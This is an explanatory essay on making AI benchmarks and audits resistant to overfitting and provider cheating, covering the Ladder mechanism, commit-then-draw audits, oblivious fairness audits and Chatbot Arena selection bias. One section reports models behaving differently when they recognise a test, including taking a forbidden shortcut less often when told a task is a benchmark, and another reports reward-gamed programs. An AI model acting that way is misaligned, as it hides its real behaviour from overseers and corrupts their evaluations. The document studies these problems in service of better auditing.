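Blum and Hardt turned the second habit into a rule for organisers. In their Ladder mechanism, the organiser keeps the test answers secret and remembers the best score announced so far. The organiser scores each new submission privately. If the new score beats the best one by more than a set margin η, the organiser announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

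This works because it restricts how much participants can learn. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each announcement must improve on the last by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η announcements, however many submissions there are. With a margin of five points, that is about twenty. Far fewer sequences of feedback are then possible, and far fewer models can result from them. Blum and Hardt count the possible models and apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once. A larger η means fewer announcements but coarser scores. With the best compromise, the announced best score stays within about

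(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true rate of the best model submitted so far, up to a constant factor and with high probability.

The guarantee covers only the leading score. Blum and Hardt did not try to guarantee accurate scores for every submission because other researchers had shown, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, that no efficient method can provide them for much more than n² adaptive submissions.

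For a hidden list of 10,000 prompts, the following table gives the largest error, in percentage points, that each of the three bounds allows with 95% confidence.

| Number of models tested | All listed before the draw | Each chosen after seeing earlier full scores | Ladder, leading score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 7 | 14 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 22 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 68 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | no limit | 17 |

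The Ladder gives a better guarantee than full scores only once there are about 50 submissions, but after that its margin of error barely grows. A margin of 16 points is still too wide to separate most competing models. These limits hold against any strategy, and typical errors are much smaller.

For actual contests, Blum and Hardt propose a version without a fixed η. The organiser compares each submission with the current best, prompt by prompt, and announces a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. They call this test a heuristic, because the submissions may no longer be independent of the prompts. In the simulated contest, the test kept the error within what chance would produce. They also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 1,785 submissions, and the rankings nearly matched Kaggle's own. This shows that the rule does little harm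 to an ordinary contest, but not much about how well it protects against overfitting, because that contest had little overfitting.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the guarantee by adding a little random noise to the comparisons and to the announced scores. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). To halve the error, an organiser needs about 5.7 times as many prompts, compared with eight times for the original Ladder and four for an ordinary random sample. The gain requires the noise, because Hardt proves that no method whose announcements stay close to the actual test scores can beat the original rate. The paper also gives a strategy that badly biases the original Ladder but not the noisy one. Nobody has shown that n^(−0.4) is the best possible rate, but any further improvement would also improve the best known method for answering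 adaptive questions about data in general, which researchers had tried to do for years without success.

Organisers can also replace the prompts as repeated use makes them less reliable. *The Everlasting Database*, by Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, proposes charging for every query and spending the money on new samples. Its guarantee holds for any number of queries, however people choose them.

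All these methods control what an honest organiser reveals about a hidden test. If the provider already holds the prompts and answers, it can score its own models as often as it likes, however little the organiser reveals. A hidden set may also become known through use. To test a model that runs on the provider's own computers, an organiser has to send the prompts there, so the provider could keep a copy. The organiser has to trust the provider not to use it.

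### Certificates that cover only the audit set

Cryptographers have developed certification schemes that let a provider prove its model is accurate without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that binds it to one model without revealing it. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the hidden model reaches a stated score on the audit data and reveals nothing else. Customers can later demand proof that their answers come from the same model. These tools rule out a false score and a secret change of model, but not all cheating.

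*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an audit gives no guarantee if the provider knows the audit data before committing to a model. In the paper's experiments, models passed an audit with more than 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. If the auditor had drawn the data after the model was final, the probability of a gap that large would have been below one in 10^200 by Hoeffding's inequality, even with 500 items, the smallest audit set in the experiments.

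Luck and colleagues got similar results for fairness. Their models appeared to treat men and women almost equally on the audit data, but on other data the difference was close to the maximum possible. The provider needed to know only a small fraction of the audit set to achieve this. Requiring proof that the provider had followed the declared training procedure did not help, and standard statistical checks on the provider's data did not reliably expose the problem.

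The main experiments used decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions, on six well-known datasets of facts about people, such as census and credit records. Luck and colleagues also report preliminary results for neural networks, but they did not test language models. The experiments therefore do not show how easily a provider could produce so large a gap in a language model, or keep it from customers who use the model every day. But for any type of model, a correct proof about the audit data covers only that data.

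Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed to this problem. Three of the six offer no protection against it. The other three do not specify when the provider sees the audit data, but suggest using public datasets, which the provider would know in advance. Luck and colleagues do not claim that the cryptography in any of the schemes is faulty. Even the three schemes that withstand the problem certify only the audit data or the questions customers have already asked, not the wider distribution.

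They therefore propose defining a sound certificate in terms of the distribution. For accuracy, let t be the highest error rate the auditor will accept and δ a small allowance for chance. The auditor passes a model if its error rate on the audit data is at most t + δ. The certificate is sound if even a dishonest provider who commits to a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ will almost certainly fail. To protect honest providers, the definition also requires that a model with a true error rate of t or less almost certainly passes. A model between the two limits may pass or fail, since no finite sample can separate rates that are arbitrarily close together.

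If the auditor draws n items at random after the provider has committed to the model, the probability of either mistake is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy (t = 30%), and the auditor draws 10,000 prompts and sets δ at 2 points, passing any model that scores at least 68%. The chance of failing a model with a true accuracy of 70% or more is then less than 1 in 1,000, as is the chance of passing one with a true accuracy below 66%. If the provider knew the prompts beforehand, no value of n gives such a bound without further assumptions about the model.

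### Models that recognise tests

A test can mislead even if the provider is honest, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

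A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into doing so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. If the effect is general, auditors will need prompts that are new to the provider and hard for the model to tell apart from ordinary use.

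## The case for drawing prompts after the model is fixed

Hoeffding's inequality holds even if the provider is dishonest, as long as the auditor draws the prompts at random after the model is final.

### The order of the steps

The auditor and the provider first agree on the prompt distribution, the number of prompts, the scoring rule and the score needed to pass. Otherwise, either side could argue for a different standard after seeing the score. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, follows the same principle by setting its statistical plan before collecting data.

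The provider then publishes a commitment to the model. A simple one is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, and no known method can find a second model with the same hash.

The auditor draws the prompts only after the model is fixed, using random numbers that neither side controls. If the auditor chose the prompts, the provider could complain that they were unusually hard, and outsiders could suspect the auditor of favouring the provider. The random numbers could come from a public lottery or a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) discusses NIST's beacon, which releases 512 random bits every minute. People who distrust NIST can combine its output with other sources. The result is random if at least one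 source is, provided that nobody can choose one source's output after seeing the rest.

Finally, the auditor runs the test and publishes every result, including failures and abandoned attempts. If a provider could run the procedure privately on ten models and publish only the best score, the selection problem would return, even though each draw was random.

If the draw comes before the commitment, the guarantee is lost, as Luck and colleagues' experiments showed.

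### Catching a tuned model with 200 prompts

Suppose a provider has tuned a model until it gets 99% of a public list right, although its true rate over the prompt distribution is 70%. The provider advertises the 99%, and the auditor agrees to accept the claim if the model gets at least 95% of 200 fresh prompts right. To pass, the model would have to beat its true rate by 25 points. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality drops the factor of 2, because only errors in one direction matter, and limits the probability of this to

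exp(−2 × 200 × 0.25²) = exp(−25),

which is less than 1 in 70 billion. The exact probability is smaller still, below 1 in 10^18. Even if the provider tried a million times, with a new model and a new draw each time, its chance of ever passing would be less than 1 in 70,000. A model that really gets 99% right would fail less than once in 100,000 tests.

Such a small number of prompts is enough here only because the exaggeration is so large. A model with a true rate of 93% would still pass about one time in six.

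To compare two models, the auditor can have both providers commit to their models, then draw fresh prompts and give the same ones to both models. Using the same prompts keeps the extra precision of a paired comparison, and neither provider knew the prompts when it committed.

### Leaving most of the work to the provider

An audit can be expensive, particularly if people have to judge the answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of the work to the provider without having to trust the provider.

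Their cheapest method needs a generator, a public program that turns random numbers into prompts. Once the model is fixed, a lottery result or beacon value determines n random inputs to the generator, so everyone ends up with the same list. Suppose the auditor wants to check k claims about the model, such as its accuracy and its rate of harmful answers, and settled on them before the draw. If

n ≥ 8·ln(2k/δ) / g²,

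then with probability at least 1 − δ, all k rates on the list are within g/4 of the true rates. Here g is the gap between the largest error in a claim that the auditor will tolerate and the smallest error that the audit must catch. For ten claims, with g at 10 points and δ at 5%, the auditor needs 4,794 prompts and gets a margin of 2.5 points.

The provider runs the model on the list once and reports a score for every prompt. The auditor then picks some of these scores at random and recomputes them. If the reported average is off by 2.5 points, at least 2.5% of the scores must be false, and 119 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Other auditors can make their own checks on the same list. Detecting an error half as large takes twice as many checks and four times as much work by the provider.

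When people do the scoring, the provider's judges and the auditor's may honestly disagree. Couteau and colleagues' method still works if g is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if the judges can differ completely on 2% of prompts and agree on the rest, g must exceed 4 points.

The provider's help saves the auditor less work when the prompts come from real users. The auditor can still leave most of the scoring to the provider but has to collect the full sample, whose size grows with 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no help from the provider can remove this requirement, except when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

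### NoCherry and the quality of a private benchmark

Many benchmarks have no generator because people write the prompts. If the organiser keeps the prompts secret, outsiders cannot judge their quality. The organiser could publish a sample, but might choose the best items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol for proving that a published sample was random. It builds on older practices such as election audits, in which auditors fix the list of ballots before a public random draw decides which ones to inspect.

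The organiser hashes every item together with a secret random number, so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the contents. It signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independently operated registration servers. A network called the League of Entropy runs a beacon that publishes a new random value every three seconds. The signed list includes the beacon's current round number, and the value two rounds later determines which items the organiser must reveal. Each server signs a receipt only if the list arrives at least a second before that value is due. Anyone can later use the receipts to check that the organiser revealed exactly the selected items. A selected item that the organiser withholds counts as a failure.

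Every required server would have to give a false time for the organiser to register a list after learning which items the beacon picked. The beacon is safe as long as fewer than a set number of its operators collude.

Suppose k of the n items are bad, meaning fabricated or flawed in a way that a reviewer would notice. If the beacon selects exactly m items, the probability that at least one bad item is among them is

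P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. NoCherry can also select each item independently with probability p, and the formula is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The two give similar results when bad items are a small share of the total. A 10% sample catches at least one of fifty bad items with probability above 0.99, but a single bad item with probability of only 0.10. At a fixed sampling rate, the size of the benchmark hardly affects these probabilities.

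These figures assume a single draw. A dishonest organiser might secretly register several versions of the list and show only the best draw. If each draw reveals the problem with probability P, the chance that at least one of g draws misses it is 1 − P^g. The table gives the results for a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which the organiser must reveal 100.

| Bad items | Caught in one draw | Escapes one draw | Escapes with five hidden attempts |
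|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

NoCherry therefore allows only one draw per name. The parties agree on a name before the audit, and each server registers at most one list under it. The organiser could still see an unfavourable draw, abandon it and blame a technical fault. To prevent this, the auditor asks the servers directly what they registered, and an audit that the organiser started but did not finish counts as failed. A real fault at one server also fails the audit. The rule also depends on limiting who can register, since an organiser with many identities can have many names. In a planned network of institutions that test video models, each institution gets one identity, by invitation.

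Karamuk and colleagues also calculate how large a penalty would deter cheating. If an organiser gains G from one undetected bad item and loses R when caught, cheating has no expected benefit when the probability of detection is at least G/(G + R). At a 10% sampling rate, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, rising to 99,999 times with five hidden attempts.

The evidence so far comes from calculations and software tests, not from real audits. In trials with three local servers and the live beacon, no two servers selected different random values for the same submission in any of the 807 accepted submissions. Committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds.

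NoCherry proves that the revealed benchmark items are a random sample of the items on the signed list. It does not prove that the list is complete or show how a model performs on it. An auditor could use the same kind of draw to choose test prompts, but the provider would have to commit to its model before the beacon value appears. Each audit makes part of the private benchmark public, so the organiser cannot run audits indefinitely.

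### Hiding the test from the provider

When a model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider sees each prompt as it arrives, no matter how late the auditor drew it. Unless the auditor can verify that the answers come from the committed model, a dishonest provider can alter them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study this problem in fairness audits of models that answer yes or no, for instance to loan applications. The auditor compares how often two groups get a yes, and fails the model if the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. If the real gap on the audit queries is d, a provider that knows the queries must change at least

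m = (d − ε) · n_min

answers to pass, where n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. In an audit of 400 queries, split evenly between the groups, two changed answers hide a gap of 0.01, or one percentage point.

Godinot and colleagues' remedy is an oblivious audit, in which the provider doesn't learn which queries the auditor uses. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate queries. The provider answers all of them and commits to the table of answers. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. A lookup takes about a millisecond in a small table and less than four seconds in an eight-gigabyte table.

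The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair enough that a random selection from it will probably pass. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

m = (d − ε + √(2·ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

answers, where N_min is the number of candidates from the smaller group. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky selection. If the 400 queries come from a balanced set of 2,000 candidates and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing, the safety margin is 21 points, and the number of changes rises from 2 to 220. This calculation requires a tolerance of at least 21 points. Under a stricter one, the provider could not be sure of a 95% chance even if it removed the gap entirely.

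The auditor can catch altered answers with canaries, queries to which it already knows the model's real answer, for example because it asked the same thing through the public service. If the provider changes m of n answers, k canaries expose it with probability

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary. In an oblivious audit, n is the size of the candidate set. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the probability of detection is 2% for two changes out of 400 and 37% for 220 out of 2,000.

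Godinot and colleagues call their result a lower bound, but the theorem only shows how many changes are enough. A provider willing to risk failing can make fewer. In the same example, ten changes would bring the gap in the candidate set down to the tolerance, and the provider would pass about half the time. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so the canaries would still catch the provider only 2% of the time. Against such a provider, hidden selection only removes the certainty of passing.

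The experiments have the same limitation. Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and calculated what it would take to hide half of each model's unfairness. The table gives four of their seven cases, with 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Changes, known queries | Changes, hidden queries | Detected, known | Detected, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
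| Criminal reoffending, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These detection rates were calculated from the formulas, not measured in actual attempts to cheat. In all seven cases the tolerance was smaller than the safety margin, so the calculation assumes the provider removes the whole gap instead of half of it, which roughly doubles the share of changed answers. If the provider removed only half, the canaries would work no better than in an ordinary audit. Detection is also poor when one group is small, as in the hate speech data, where the smaller group makes up about 8% of the candidates.

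Godinot and colleagues expect the approach to work for any type of model and for many other measures. With a language model, the provider would have to generate an answer to every candidate prompt, including the many the auditor never looks at.

### Manipulation-proof audits and private knowledge

In earlier work, Yan and Zhang asked whether an auditor could choose queries so well that changing the model afterwards would not matter. In their framework, the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, and a changed model must still give the same answers to the auditor's queries. An audit is manipulation-proof if all models of that type that give the same answers have nearly the same fairness gap.

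For very flexible models this is close to hopeless. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the provider's models can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing the queries does better than random sampling. Random sampling does not achieve much either. The fairness gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the range of gaps still possible after the audit has a width of

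2 − (share of one group queried + share of the other group queried).

After an audit that covers 10% of all possible queries about each group, the width is 1.8, so almost any gap is still possible. In experiments on three datasets, audits of more flexible types of model were easier to manipulate. These results are consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an accurate estimate for a model that stays the same. An auditor therefore has to hold the provider to the whole model, because holding the provider only to its test answers rules out very little.

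An auditor who knows something about the right answers can also check whether the provider's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this check gives no protection if the provider has the same knowledge, because the provider can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible.

An auditor's private knowledge helps, but not always enough. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues gave auditors between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples, drawn from celebrity photographs and census data on employment. For the easy task of recognising a smile, the amount of unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero as the auditor had more examples. In the other cases shown, some unfairness stayed hidden even with the most examples. When honest models make many mistakes, an auditor struggles to tell altered answers from ordinary errors.

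### Benchmarks that keep replacing their questions

A full audit of every new model is a lot of work, so some organisers renew the test instead. An early example is Dynabench (2021), a platform where people create new test questions with the help of models. By contrast, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs the same hundred or so private tests on most of its models every day. This shows how scores change over time, but the prompts are new to a provider only the first time.

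Tests are easy to renew when a computer generates the questions. *WeightBench* (2026) tests whether language models can work directly with a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The benchmark generates its networks from a random seed, then rearranges their weights without changing the networks' outputs, so memorising the layout of an earlier network doesn't help a model. If a beacon supplied a new seed after all the competing models were final, the test would be a fresh draw from the generator.

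New questions give the guarantee only for models that were final before anyone outside the organising team saw the questions. If an organiser replaces its questions every month, a model released a week later may already have trained on the new ones. Keeping the questions secret avoids this at first, but *AgentFairBench*, which keeps part of its data private, warns that secrecy does not prevent every form of gaming and works only for models that the organisers can rerun themselves.

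The range of possible questions also has to be large. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes AI systems that were rewarded for writing fast programs, with some test settings held back to check that the speed gains carried over. When those settings came from a short public list, a model could guess them from what it had learned in training. One winning program was specialised for a standard setting that nobody had mentioned to the model. A random draw gives little protection if the provider can prepare for every question that might be drawn without doing well on the wider range of tasks that matter to users.

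### Objections to fresh draws

Others can repeat a test on fresh prompts only after the auditor publishes them, but doing so is then as easy as with any public list. If the prompts came from a generator and a public random value, anyone can recreate them exactly. Other testers can also draw a second sample. For a model with a true rate of 73%, the results from two samples of 1,000 prompts should have less than a 5% chance of differing by more than 4 percentage points. A much larger difference would suggest that the model had changed or that someone had not followed the procedure, problems that repeating a test on a public list cannot reveal.

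Comparing models over time is a more serious difficulty. If a tester runs one model in spring and another in autumn on different draws, their results can't be paired by prompt, so small leads are harder to detect. If the autumn prompts are also harder because different people wrote them, a margin of error won't account for that difference.

The simplest remedy is to run the older model on the new prompts, if it is still available. Otherwise, a tester can estimate test difficulty and model ability together, using results from models that were run on more than one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for whole benchmarks, and changing the benchmark that sets the scale made very little difference to its ability estimates. Such estimates still depend on the assumptions of a statistical model, so they lack the guarantee that a single draw of prompts gives without those assumptions.

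Providers can train the next version of a model on the prompts once they have seen them, so later tests also need a new draw. New prompts are easy to produce with a program but take much more work if experts write them. An organiser can reduce this work by testing many models on one draw, provided that all of them are final before the draw, since the margin of error grows only slowly with the number of models. A few hundred prompts are enough to expose a gross exaggeration, but detecting rare failures takes far more.

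Someone also has to decide which prompts matter, because random sampling cannot determine that. A provider may legitimately improve its model on the agreed distribution, since the test measures performance there, but this helps customers only if their prompts are similar. According to Couteau and colleagues, a certificate based on generated prompts carries over to real use only if the two distributions are close, as measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. If the distance is 10 points, the success rate in real use may be up to 10 points lower than the certified one. The error can be much larger for small groups of users, because a generator could misrepresent every prompt from a group that makes up 1% of users and the distance might still be only one point.

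Finally, the model that customers use has to be the one the provider committed to. Providers often change models after release. In a trial in July 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model at about that time. Their later test, over two weeks in August, is weaker evidence. The ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 changed from day to day, but they averaged 73% and 72% on about a hundred tests, so chance alone could explain the changes in ranking.

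Special hardware or a cryptographic proof can show that answers come from the model a provider committed to. Without either, an auditor needs answers from a source the provider does not control. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show that an auditor with access only to an audit interface cannot tell an honest provider from one that answers audits with a different model that meets the standard. They propose comparing the audit answers with what ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In a test on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor still detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to measure the accuracy of such guesses with independent data, because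 a provider that could influence the estimate could pass its changes off as guessing errors.

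## How far selection and tuning distort published comparisons

Public leaderboards have sometimes let providers withhold results. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Most of the prompts are new, so a provider cannot prepare for each one, but it can still enter many versions of a model and publish the score of only one.

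### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The Arena turns votes into scores on a scale like the one chess players use. Setting ties aside, a model with score S_A beats one with score S_B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of matches, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 2 million Chatbot Arena matches, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected about 5,800 matches from the site between January and March 2025 to look for models that providers were testing under aliases. Providers could withdraw these models without their scores becoming public. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27 such models in March, just before it released Llama 4, while Google had ten over the three months and academic labs had none. Meta had another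 16 on the leaderboard for vision models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test its researchers ran because they could not see how Meta's variants had scored. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, in Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. At this precision, a provider that publishes the better of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average.

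Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model. The two had performed about equally well in Cohere's internal tests, but they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version.

The paper estimates the effect of testing more variants by simulating a family of models whose true scores vary around 1,200. Its summary puts the gain from ten variants at about 100 points, but its detailed account puts the gain from twenty at about 50. These results are inconsistent, because the best of twenty cannot be lower on average than the best of ten from the same family. If the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second implies about 27. The 38-point gap between the two real versions fits the smaller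 spread better, though a single pair is weak evidence.

### Luck and real differences between variants

Some of the simulated gain is real. If 27 variants differ in quality and the provider releases the one Arena voters like best, its users get a better model by those voters' standards. A rival with only one entry can fairly complain about unequal treatment, but the winner's score is too high only by the amount that luck added.

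*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the distortion that comes from luck. Resampling 4,676 Arena matches showed that the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 45 points too high, but the typical model in this sample had only 163 matches. The gain from luck shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. The typical model has 3,464 votes when it first appears on the live leaderboard, and for that number Messing projects a gain of only 10 points.

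The estimates therefore differ because the simulation includes real differences between variants as well as luck, and because the effect of luck depends on the number of votes.

| Source of the estimate | Variants | What it counts | Gain or gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, simulation (summary) | 10 | luck and real differences | about 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation (detailed account) | 20 | luck and real differences | about 50 |
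| Singh and colleagues, live test, identical copies | 2 | luck | 17 (one trial) |
| Singh and colleagues, live test, different versions | 2 | luck and real differences | 38 (one trial) |
| Messing, 163 matches per model | 27 | luck | 45 |
| Messing, 3,464 votes per model | 27 | luck | 10 |

Ten points is a small difference in quality, but it can change a model's rank because Arena scores are close together. In the live test, four models fell within a 17-point gap. Messing also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that removing 0.003% of the votes is enough to change which model comes first.

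Selection can raise scores more on leaderboards where a language model is the judge. A provider that can choose among judges and instructions, as well as among variants, can exploit a judge's quirks, and extra prompts do not average these out. With one judge and one wording of the instructions, Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 gains 56 points with 163 matches per model and 41 points with 3,464. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduces these gains to 32 and 7 points.

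When answers are either right or wrong, some choices about how to run the test affect scores much more than others. On MMLU, four wordings of the instructions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 needs a harness, the software that lets a model use tools. Messing estimates that how well a model suits a particular harness shifts its score with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A provider that tried six harnesses and reported the best result would therefore gain about 4 points on average.

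### The organisers' reply

The Arena's operators first answered that they publish a score only for the model that a provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes this reply, found it disappointing because a provider can still test dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score. According to The Decoder, the operators also denied that entering several variants automatically brings an advantage, and pointed out that their code and millions of user interactions are public. Outsiders can use these to check the published ranking, but they cannot see the scores of withdrawn variants.

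In a longer statement, *Our Response*, Arena's operators promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, and to mark retired models. They had previously listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would now label the score "provisional" until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes. They argued that selection bias vanishes rapidly as new votes come in.

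The arithmetic supports their point about luck. Messing estimates that the best of 27 equally good variants, with 2,000 votes each, would score about 13 points too high. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones halves the error, and after 10,000 votes in total it is below 3 points. Counting only the new votes would remove it immediately. The threshold of more than ten models is harder to defend, because luck inflates the top score among ten variants by about three quarters as much as it does among 27.

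A provider with many entries can also learn which style of answer voters like, and collecting new votes does not remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues therefore asked the operators to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a provider may test at once, for example to three.

### What happened with Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, repeats TechCrunch's explanation that the Arena version may have been slightly different from the one users had, and optimised by Meta for conversation. If so, the score could be accurate for that version but of little use for judging the model users could get.

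Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* traces the quotation to an interview LeCun gave the Financial Times as he was leaving to start his own company. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a January 2026 Ars Technica page for the same words.

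Unlike private testing on the Arena, choosing the best variant separately for each benchmark produces a table of results that no single model achieved. If five variants were equally good and their scores on each benchmark varied with a standard deviation of one point, the numbers in the table would be about 1.2 points too high on average. LeCun's remark is good evidence that this practice occurred, but we can't tell from it how far off the published scores were.

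### Training on a leaderboard's own prompts

Private testing also gives a provider data, because every match sends a user's prompt to the models being compared. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

These prompts help predict later ones. Among about 197,000 conversations that Cohere received through the Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A provider has therefore already seen a small share of the prompts it receives on the Arena.

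To measure the value of the data, the researchers trained three versions of one small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. A language model judged each version against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

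Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves a model's Arena results without improving the model in general. The experiment clearly shows the first part, but the second depends on MMLU, which is a poor measure of how well a model handles open-ended requests. Training on real users' prompts may also help a model serve other users better, and only a test on open-ended prompts from another source could show whether it does.

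Suspicion also arises when a provider pays for a benchmark. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model with results on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the organisation that created the benchmark, kept the arrangement secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Their account does not show that the score was inflated, but its credibility depended on a promise that readers did not know about.

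Organisers' choices can also distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts while the prompts change. The share of Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, even though no provider had manipulated the results.

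### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tasks into one score. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 2026) calculated how many of those tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They took real tables of scores and assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else.

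Under a plain average, the calculation is simple. Let m be the number of tasks, Δ the model's distance behind the leader in average score, and G₁, G₂ and so on its distances from a perfect score on each task, largest first. The developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m·Δ.

Suppose a model scores 60% on each of 24 tasks, and its average is 5 points below the leader's. To catch up, it must gain 120 points in total across the tasks. Raising one score to 100% adds 40 points, so perfect scores on three tasks would close the gap.

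Another way to combine tasks is the mean win rate. On each task, a model's win rate is the share of models that it equals or beats, and the leaderboard averages these shares. A perfect score on a task therefore counts no more than a narrow first place. Suppose a model has a win rate of 90% on each of the 24 tasks, and the leader averages 98%. To catch up, the model must gain 192 percentage points in total, but it can gain at most 10 on each task, so the developer has to train on at least 20 tasks.

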